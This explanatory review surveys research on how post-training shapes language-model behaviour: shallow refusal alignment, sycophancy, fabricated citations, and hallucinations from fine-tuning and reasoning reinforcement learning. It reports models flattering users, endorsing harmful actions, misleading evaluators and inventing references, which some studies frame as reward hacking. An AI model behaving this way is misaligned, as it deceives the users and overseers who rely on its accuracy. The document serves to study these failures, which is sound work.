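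The rest of the drop came from small shifts across all the neurons. A little over half of these shifts moved the model's internal state away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. When Yang and colleagues copied the shifts of four large groups of neurons that reduced toxicity, toxicity fell more than it did with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. Training had therefore strengthened neurons that work against toxic language, as well as suppressing a few that promote it.

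### How far into an answer the change reaches

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that post-training had mainly changed how answers begin in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They compared the base and chat versions of each model on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, measuring the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions for each token. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

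Changing how a response begins is often enough to make a model refuse a harmful request. Llama's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to such requests, and a model that has begun to refuse usually continues. Even with the base version of Llama, when Qi and colleagues started its answers with a refusal, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal's wording.

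They suggest that the training data explains the pattern. People who write example answers don't normally start to comply with a harmful request and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards only for answers it produces. Once it reliably begins with a refusal, it almost never produces answers that start by complying, so how it would continue them hardly affects its reward.

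Later work gives a more general explanation. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that SFT, RLHF and DPO all concentrate their updates on early tokens, partly because these tokens influence everything that follows. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this for SFT and DPO, under an assumption about how consistently a model continues what it has begun.

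But training can also affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents training examples in stages. In three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe answers about three times as much in total. Between the 20th and the 100th token, its average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. So the shallow effect that Qi and colleagues measured depends at least partly on the training method, and even standard DPO had some effect well into the answer.

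A model's internal state can also contain more information than its output reveals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could detect harmful content from the internal state of aligned models, and that the signal grew clearer as a harmful answer went on. The signal was strongest at the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn and weak at the ordinary words of the answer. Part of it may date from pretraining. Even so, a model's failure to stop partway through a harmful answer doesn't prove that it lacks the relevant information.

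All of these measurements concern refusals. A false date or a biased rating usually comes later in an answer, and no one would expect a change in the opening words to correct it. These experiments do not establish whether training for accuracy is equally shallow.

### Do models return to what they learned in pretraining?

If training only suppresses a behaviour, a little further training might bring it back. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim that models are "elastic", meaning they tend to return to the patterns of their pretraining. In their theoretical argument, they treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data. Under further training, the model's fit to each dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size, so its fit to the small alignment dataset degrades much faster than its fit to the huge pretraining dataset.

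In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as safe conversation, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour started out better but deteriorated faster, and then levelled off. The initial drop was faster in larger models (among versions with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining data.

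This is weaker evidence about RLHF than the paper's title suggests, because the experiments used SFT, with no preference training or KL penalty. The fast drop may also have a simpler explanation, which is that a model that has learned a behaviour well assigns very low probability to examples of the opposite, so those examples cause large updates. In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues found that training a model back towards an earlier stage of its fine-tuning was easier than training it forward to a later one, but some of the differences were tiny, such as training losses of 0.1719 and 0.1721 for one model and dataset.

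Preference training can also succeed where SFT fails. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested OLMo-2 7B at successive stages of training for "goal displacement", in which the model gives advice that neglects what the user wants to achieve. One form of it occurred in 52.3% of cases both in the base model and after SFT, but in 13.8% after DPO. That is a large change in behaviour, although counting outputs can't determine whether the underlying tendency remains.

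The most relevant comparison for hallucination is in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025), which examines how models represent facts before and after post-training. Du, Li and colleagues had models judge whether statements were true, using pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied parts of the model's internal state from the true statement into its processing of the false one, and recorded where this made the model more inclined to answer "true". The resulting maps were nearly identical for the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. Results for Mistral-7B were similar.

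Internal states copied from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that the post-trained model had developed new ways of representing the same facts. Du and colleagues also looked for directions in the internal state that separate one kind of text from another. The direction that separates true statements from false ones changed little during post-training, but the one that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers changed considerably. On this evidence, post-training affects whether a model answers more than it affects which facts the model has stored.

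## What human raters reward

A labeler can see within seconds whether an answer is clear, polite and confident, but checking whether it is true can take much longer. Suppose a model answers a legal question and cites a court case. To check the citation, the labeler has to find the case, confirm that its name matches the reference, and read enough of the ruling to see whether it supports the claim. If she skips this, an invented case earns the answer as much credit as a real one.

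Raters don't prefer falsehoods as such, but they also reward qualities that need not go together with accuracy.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 2. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates are out of date.

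The assistants commented more positively on poems, arguments and solutions to mathematics problems when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negatively when the user claimed to dislike it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. If the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake in their analysis, even though they could identify the right poet when asked.

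To test whether human preferences encourage this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the labeler's choice from a weighted sum of these features. It got 71.3% of unseen choices right, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

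Raters were more likely to prefer a response if it was truthful or if it agreed with the user's beliefs. Agreement was consistently among the best predictors of their preference, though not always the best. No single feature changed the probability that a response would be preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but under the reward formula with β = 0.1, even a 56% preference multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 11.

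When Sharma and colleagues trained a model against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also tried best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This gave less truthful answers with the ordinary reward model than with a modified version that scored each answer as if the user had explicitly asked for the truth. The reward model could therefore detect some falsehoods that its ordinary scores did not penalise enough. Both people and reward models usually favoured a response that corrected a user's misconception over a convincingly written one that confirmed it, but not always.

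Preference training is not the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed five lineages of open models through 13 checkpoints, or versions saved at successive stages of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint did so to some degree, including those that had been through SFT but not yet preference training. Base models may rarely give in partly because they have little tendency to act as an assistant in a conversation.

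Most of the post-trained models that Yao and colleagues tested gave up confident answers as often as uncertain ones when the user's objection named an alternative answer. A model that treated the objection as evidence would give up its uncertain answers more readily.

### How users rate flattery

These tests count how often a model agrees but don't measure how users perceive the agreement. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise sycophancy research for leaving out human perception. A model that changes its answer after an objection might seem flattering to one user and merely polite to another. Users might also dislike being flattered.

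People seem to like sycophancy, at least in personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta approved of what a user had done or planned to do. The prompts were 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 descriptions of harmful actions and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong.

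On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts, although the forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

These percentages leave out responses that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. On the requests for advice, the median model took a side in only 885 responses. The human endorsement rate on the Reddit posts was zero because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts with a verdict against the writer. A model that disagrees with Reddit may be lenient rather than flattering, but siding with the writer half the time is still a lot.

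The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Participants who got the sycophantic responses felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10%.

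They still trusted the sycophantic model more and rated its responses as better. In a preprint with the same title, which covers two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a 9% increase in rated quality in both. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*, reports that participants found sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses about equally objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery.

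The experiments differ from RLHF in two ways. Each participant saw only one kind of response, whereas a labeler compares several. Participants also judged advice about themselves, or about someone they imagined being. A labeler usually ranks answers to a stranger's question and may more easily notice when an answer is too kind. The results therefore apply most directly to training on ratings from a chatbot's own users.

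Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it. This claim seems too strong, since sycophancy can also embarrass a developer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

### Fabricated citations

Raters can also reward an answer for looking well researched. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained with human feedback learn to mislead their evaluators without being trained to, which they called "U-Sophistry", for unintended sophistry. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes it as the closest precedent for a large study of invented references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. In this case, an answer that looks sourced stands in for one that has real sources.

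Naboulsi published the predictions and the planned analysis before querying any model. The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and the rest had no correct citation. Twelve checkpoints answered every question. They were the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of three models whose weights anyone can download (Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B).

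On the questions about rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final versions. Part of this rise occurs because base models seldom cite anything, and Naboulsi counted an answer without citations as free of fabrication. Only 5.3% of the answers from OLMo's base model contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for its final version.

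The clearest result comes from varying the prompt while keeping the model the same. Each model answered every question under four prompts, including a neutral one and one that asked for at least two citations. The table shows the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
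| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The difference between the two changes is 47.8 points. Longer answers have more room for citations, so the models were also tested with a prompt that called for a thorough answer of similar length but didn't mention sources. Post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of these answers, 28 points lower than with the prompt for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

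When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the difference shrank from 47.8 points to 41.5. One of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. We therefore can't safely conclude that base models in general fabricate less when asked for citations.

Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions about rarely cited works. A model has little chance of recalling such a work and no chance of recalling one that doesn't exist, so Naboulsi reasoned that a difference between the two groups would point to rewards rather than ignorance. This prediction failed. Fabrication rose in all three groups, and the extra rise for rarely cited works was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected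 size with twelve checkpoints. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

The timing of the increase also makes it hard to blame raters. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after SFT, 17 times as high after DPO and still 17 times as high in the final versions. Most of the increase therefore came from imitating example answers, before preference training began. DPO may have multiplied the odds by a further 1.7, but the estimates for the two stages overlap considerably.

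Instruction-following alone could also explain the pattern. A model that has learned to do as users ask, but can't look anything up, will invent sources when a user asks for them. As Naboulsi acknowledges, only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward causes the pattern.

The study does show how a careless scoring system could make matters worse. Naboulsi built a simple preference model that scored answers only on surface features of their citations, such as number and format, and not on whether the cited works existed. In pairs of answers from OLMo's base and final versions, it scored the final version higher 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52%, and almost all of these pairs were ties. The preference model was rewarding the number of citations, not their scholarly appearance. The experiment doesn't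 show whether commercial reward models do the same.

Naboulsi also tested whether fabricated citations could be detected from the internal state of Tülu 3 8B. A classifier trained on that state at some citations could usually tell fabricated citations from real ones in answers to other questions. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The internal state therefore contains information that might help detect fabricated citations, but this doesn't show that the model knows they are fake.

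The citations took so much work to check that a labeler might not bother. In a sample of 50, automatic searches of scholarly and legal databases agreed with Naboulsi's own labels only 46% of the time. Adding a language model with web search raised agreement to 96%, but on a harder sample of 150 the combined system was right only about 72% of the time. Partway through the study, the checking model began labeling citations as fabricated more often, for unknown reasons. Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others, so the differences between stages are more reliable than the rates themselves.

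Naboulsi was also the only person who labelled citations by hand, so no one has measured whether a second annotator would agree. All the models were open-weight, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models.

### Can better labels fix this?

If preference training goes wrong because raters choose well-written falsehoods, one remedy is to correct their choices. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of DPO called F-DPO. Each response in the training data gets a label h, which is 0 if the response is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination.

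F-DPO first uses the labels to reorder the pairs. Suppose a rater sees two answers about the capital of Australia and prefers an elegant sentence naming Sydney to the single word "Canberra". The preferred answer is false (h = 1) and the rejected one is factual (h = 0), so F-DPO swaps them and trains the model to prefer "Canberra". If both answers are factual, or both are false, F-DPO keeps the rater's choice.

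F-DPO also adds a margin to the loss:

loss = −log σ(β · (m − λ · Δh))

As in ordinary DPO, m is the shift in log-odds towards the preferred answer. After the swap, Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer contains a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The constant λ is 100 in the main experiments.

The margin keeps DPO updating on a pair for longer. Ordinary DPO scales its update on each pair by σ(−β · m), which shrinks as m grows. With β = 0.1, this factor falls from 0.5 at the start to less than 0.01 once m reaches 50. With a margin of 100, it starts at almost 1, is still above 0.99 when m is 50, and falls to 0.5 only when m reaches 100. This helps because Chen and colleagues found that ordinary DPO often stops updating on a pair while the rejected answer is still more probable.

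Chaduvula and colleagues started with about 80,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label the responses. They had a language model write false versions of correct answers, added these to the data, and ended up with 45,000 pairs. They then trained seven models that had already been post-trained. Each hallucination rate below is the share of answers to held-out prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored under 5 out of 10 for factuality.

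| Model | Before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in every case, although Gemma-2-2B still ended up slightly worse than it began. In Qwen3-8B, most of the improvement came from the margin. Swapping the misordered pairs cut the rate only from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the margin without the swap cut it to 15.0%. So giving factual errors more weight in training mattered more than correcting the raters' choices.

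These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results. Its labelling instructions counted vague, incomplete or unverifiable responses as hallucinations, as well as false ones. Its factuality scores also reflected other qualities. In one published example, it gave a response 1 out of 10 for factuality because the response went along with a request for help in breaking an agency's encryption. A model could raise its score on such prompts by refusing more often.

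On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0% after F-DPO. But on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. Because these questions need no judge, this result is better evidence that F-DPO made a model more accurate, at least about common misconceptions.

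Ordinary preference data records which answer raters preferred, but F-DPO also needs a label for whether each answer is true. The raters hadn't checked this, so Chaduvula and colleagues used a model that saw only the question and the answer, without any sources. That model can catch the mistake about Sydney, but it is unlikely to judge an obscure court case correctly, because it may have no more information than the model that wrote the answer. If it accepts an invented case and marks an unfamiliar real one as unverifiable, F-DPO will override the preference of even a rater who looked up both cases.

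## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can add false statements

Post-training can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. In SFT, this can happen even if every example answer is true. Suppose a labeler writes an answer that names the founder of her home town. If the base model never learned this fact, the example trains it to state something its stored knowledge doesn't support. By 2023, John Schulman, Yoav Goldberg and others had suggested that such examples teach models to make things up.

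### New facts in supervised fine-tuning

Gekhman and colleagues tested this idea on Google's PaLM 2-S base model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which facts the model already knew, they collected 170 answers to each question using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

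The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples barely lowered accuracy. After 50 passes the model had learned all the examples, and accuracy was lower when the data contained more unknown facts.

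A linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole dataset. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training.

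The loss was far greater for a model trained only on unknown facts. On questions that PaLM 2-S had reliably answered correctly before fine-tuning, this model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. So the model was losing facts it had learned in pretraining.

Accuracy also fell on types of question that did not appear in the training data. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places, for example, could make the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues inferred that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge did not support. When they replaced the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", longer training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered, although it declined more than 40% of the test questions. But this change also removed the new facts from the training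 data, so the experiment can't show whether the habit or the facts caused the drop in accuracy.

### Interference between new and old facts

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the facts in the fine-tuning data cause hallucinations. It counts an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning, so it measures a kind of forgetting.

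They repeated the earlier experiment on three open models, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In Qwen 2.5-1.5B, the smallest of the three, accuracy on other known facts rose to 93% while the model learned the format of the questions, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the data contained no unknown facts. The larger models showed the same trends.

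One remedy is to update only part of the network. A language model's attention layers move information between tokens, while its feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to store many of the model's facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, the model still learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all of the old ones. Updating only the feed-forward layers was no better than ordinary SFT.

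For cases where developers do want the model to learn the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They fine-tuned the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy of it, and continued training on all the data with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. The penalty is a KL divergence, much like the KL penalty in RLHF.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
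|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT on known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | within 1.5 points of ordinary SFT | about 91% |

Penalising changes to the model's weights instead of its predictions did much less, leaving accuracy on known facts between 78% and 84%.

Ordinary training data contains a smaller share of new facts. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts was 82.0% before training and 79.5% after ordinary SFT, compared with 85.2% after self-distillation and 86.0% when training changed only the attention layers. Self-distillation did not make the model worse at following instructions. On this evidence, fine-tuning on a typical dataset causes a fairly small loss of accuracy on known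 facts, and the loss is easy to reduce.

### Why similar names cause forgetting

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught models which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both kinds perfectly. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points if the invented names resembled real ones, but by at most 4 points if they were codes.

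In a test with 10,000 invented places, Kaplan and colleagues also replaced one or two parts of each name with pieces of code. The model forgot more when its internal representations of the new names, before fine-tuning, were more like those of real cities. It lost 2.1 points with pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 with the mixtures, and 10.3 with the full names.

They explain this with a simplified model of memory. Each place x has a vector k_x, called its key, and each answer y has a vector u_y. A matrix W stores the facts, and the score of answer y for place x is u_y · (W k_x). The model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new place with answer a changes W, and this changes the score of every answer y for an old place as well:

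change in score = η · [u_y · (u_a − ū)] · [k_new · k_old]

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, because the keys of Bergadena and Milan overlap. After enough such steps, "Greece" may score higher than "Italy" for Milan. A random code's key overlaps much less with Milan's, so learning the code's country hardly changes Milan's scores.

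This account predicts that a model will first forget the facts for which the correct answer has only a small margin over the next-best answer. It is too simplified to predict how many facts the model will forget.

Kaplan and colleagues think their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that SFT teaches models to answer without support, since models should learn that habit whether the new places have names or codes. The results are good evidence about the loss of known facts. But they tested only questions that the model used to answer correctly, so they did not measure whether SFT also makes a model more likely to guess about things it never knew, which could happen alongside the loss of known facts.

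### How a correct answer rewards false reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a model can pick up false statements that it wrote itself. Developers train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, largely with outcome rewards. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward r (say, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't) with the average for a group of answers to the same question:

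advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The reasoning counts as part of the answer, so all of its sentences get the same advantage as the conclusion. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer is Mount Everest, but the reasoning includes a claim that Mount Everest is in Arizona. The model drops this claim before it answers, but because the final answer is right, training reinforces the false claim too.

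Exploring a wrong path and backing out of it can help a model solve a math problem. When a question only requires recall, there is little to explore, and any wrong path the model takes is a false statement about the world.

Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether models memorise these statements. They trained six open Qwen3 and OLMo models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, and QuALITY, which covers articles and short books. They had first taught the models the content of these articles and books through further pretraining. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false claim, according to GPT-4.1-mini, which checked them against the original stories or web sources.

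For each training question, the researchers took one attempt that reached the correct answer and extracted a false fact from its reasoning. They turned this fact into a multiple-choice question whose options were the false fact and three invented alternatives. The memorization score is the percentage of times that later versions of the model pick the false fact, minus the percentage just before the model trained on it. A score of 5 means that the model picks the false fact 5 percentage points more often after training.

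The score averaged 4.83 points and was positive for every model on both datasets. For comparison, Atmakuru and Goyal extracted false facts from reasoning about questions that the models never trained on, and these averaged 0.17 points. The difference suggests that the increase comes from training on the particular answers, not from a general change in the models. Isolating the effect of the reward would require a further comparison, with false facts from incorrect answers to the same training questions.

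False claims that the model later retracted in its reasoning scored only 0.08 points lower on average than those it did not retract. This would be expected if all tokens share one advantage, because training would then reinforce the false claim together with its retraction.

Harder questions produced more memorisation, possibly because the formula for the advantage gives more weight to rare correct answers. A correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 if it is the only correct one out of eight, but about 0.4 if seven of the eight are correct. A false sentence in a rare correct answer may therefore get more than six times as much reinforcement as one in a common correct answer.

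The models also became less likely to reject the false facts. When "None of the above" replaced one of the invented alternatives and was the right choice, the models picked it 7.23 percentage points less often after training on the false fact. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on QuALITY, the rate fell from 41.6% to 24.0%. This is a narrow form of abstention and may not predict how often a model answers "I don't know" in conversation.

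Further training did not erase the false facts. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, a common setting, lowered the score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points on average. A heavier penalty might lower it more.

All of these scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they do not measure how often a model makes false statements in free text, as Atmakuru and Goyal point out. Atmakuru and Goyal also tested something closer to ordinary use, the probability that the model writes the false fact in response to the original question, and found that it rose sharply after training. But a false fact can become more probable and still be too unlikely to appear in most answers.

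One possible remedy is to judge each sentence of the reasoning, which Li and Ng (2025) did in *The Hallucination Dilemma* with an automatic checker that compares sentences with passages from Wikipedia. If a correct answer contains a sentence that contradicts the passages, their method reverses the sign of the advantage for that sentence, so training makes it less likely. The method beat ordinary GRPO on mathematics and on a test of telling true answers from false ones.

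The method needs reliable evidence for every question, and gathering that evidence for long reasoning takes a lot of resources. Atmakuru and Goyal also note that a model may need to propose false ideas in order to reject them. Penalizing every false sentence could suppress the exploration that makes reasoning useful in mathematics.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

If outcome rewards reinforce false statements, we might expect reasoning models to hallucinate more than other models. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025) provides some evidence for this. It compares o3 and o4-mini with an earlier reasoning model, o1, on questions about people (PersonQA) and on about 4,000 short factual questions (SimpleQA).

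| Model | PersonQA: correct | PersonQA: hallucinated | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1 but also gave more correct answers. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. The system card does not give the denominators, but the figures fit this explanation if they are shares of all questions. In that case, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 left only 8%. o3's share of correct answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of false answers was 17 points higher. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world.

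These figures can't show that reasoning causes hallucination, because o1 is a reasoning model too. The same May 2025 paper by Li and Ng, later published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, makes a more relevant comparison between reasoning models and similar models without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no reasoning training. R1 also did worse on two other tests.

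However, the results for OpenAI models in the same paper show the opposite. On TruthfulQA, o1 scored 62.4% and GPT-4o scored 59.0%, and o1 also scored higher on the other two tests. Some of the lowest scores are also suspicious. In one test, a model has to decide which of two answers is correct, so guessing should get about 50%, but several reasoning models scored below 35%, and one scored 11.6%. This might be partly because the models didn't always give an answer in the required form.

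Li and Ng's theoretical explanation is also that outcome rewards make training noisy and can leave a model stuck on a confident wrong answer. Both problems are plausible when correct answers are rare, but they better explain why training might fail to remove an error than why it would add one.

In the same month, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* that the answer depends on how developers train the model. Four models that had SFT on examples of reasoning followed by reinforcement learning became more accurate on both SimpleQA and TriviaQA. R1, for example, got 28.5% of SimpleQA questions right, compared with 23.8% for V3. Models that had only one of the two stages mostly got worse, and they tended to repeat the same faulty line of thought or give a final answer that did not match their reasoning. The extreme case was MiMo-7B-RL-Zero,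 which had reinforcement learning without SFT and fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

R1 therefore looks better than V3 in one paper and worse in the other. The papers used different tests and measures. SimpleQA and TriviaQA mostly require recall, while TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions. Yao, Liu and colleagues reported accuracy, which counts a false answer and an abstention the same way. If V3 abstained more often, R1 could have given both more correct answers and more false ones, as o3 did on PersonQA.

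### Separating training from thinking

A better way to test the effect of reasoning is to switch it on and off in a single model. *HalluWorld* (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, two Anthropic models from 2026. Reasoning reduced errors on questions the models could answer by reading the supplied text carefully, but increased errors on questions that required working out what would happen next.

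| Model | Reading the text: without → with reasoning | Predicting consequences: without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% → 1.1% | 19.7% → 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7% → 1.7% | 20.1% → 25.2% |

One suggested explanation is that a long simulation gives the model more chances to invent an intermediate step. A careful reader can instead go back and check the text.

Reasoning also has mixed effects on recall. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on TriviaQA. Reasoning corrected some wrong answers but overturned some right ones, and an overall score shows only the net effect. For Qwen3-32B, Yao, Liu and colleagues had found that reasoning raised accuracy from 61.1% to 65.1%, so in that model the corrections outnumbered the new mistakes.

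*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models. Yet longer reasoning did not raise a reasoning model's rate. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning level than at its low one, though it often exceeded the length limit at the medium and high levels. The higher rate among reasoning models may therefore come from how developers trained them rather than from the reasoning itself.

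This would explain how both sides of the dispute can be right. Reasoning can help a finished model retrieve a fact or notice a mistake, while the training that taught it to reason may have made it answer more often or memorise false statements. Newer reasoning models can therefore hallucinate less on some tasks, but not necessarily on all of them. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (January 2026) still described the question as open for models that have gone through full post-training.

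Nobody has yet shown a direct trade-off between reasoning and factual reliability. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and found none that established that one specific change, with everything else held equal, improved a model's reasoning and made it less factually reliable. Most of the sources compared whole systems that differed in their data, rewards and training stages at once. Yu and colleagues note that this does not rule out a trade-off.

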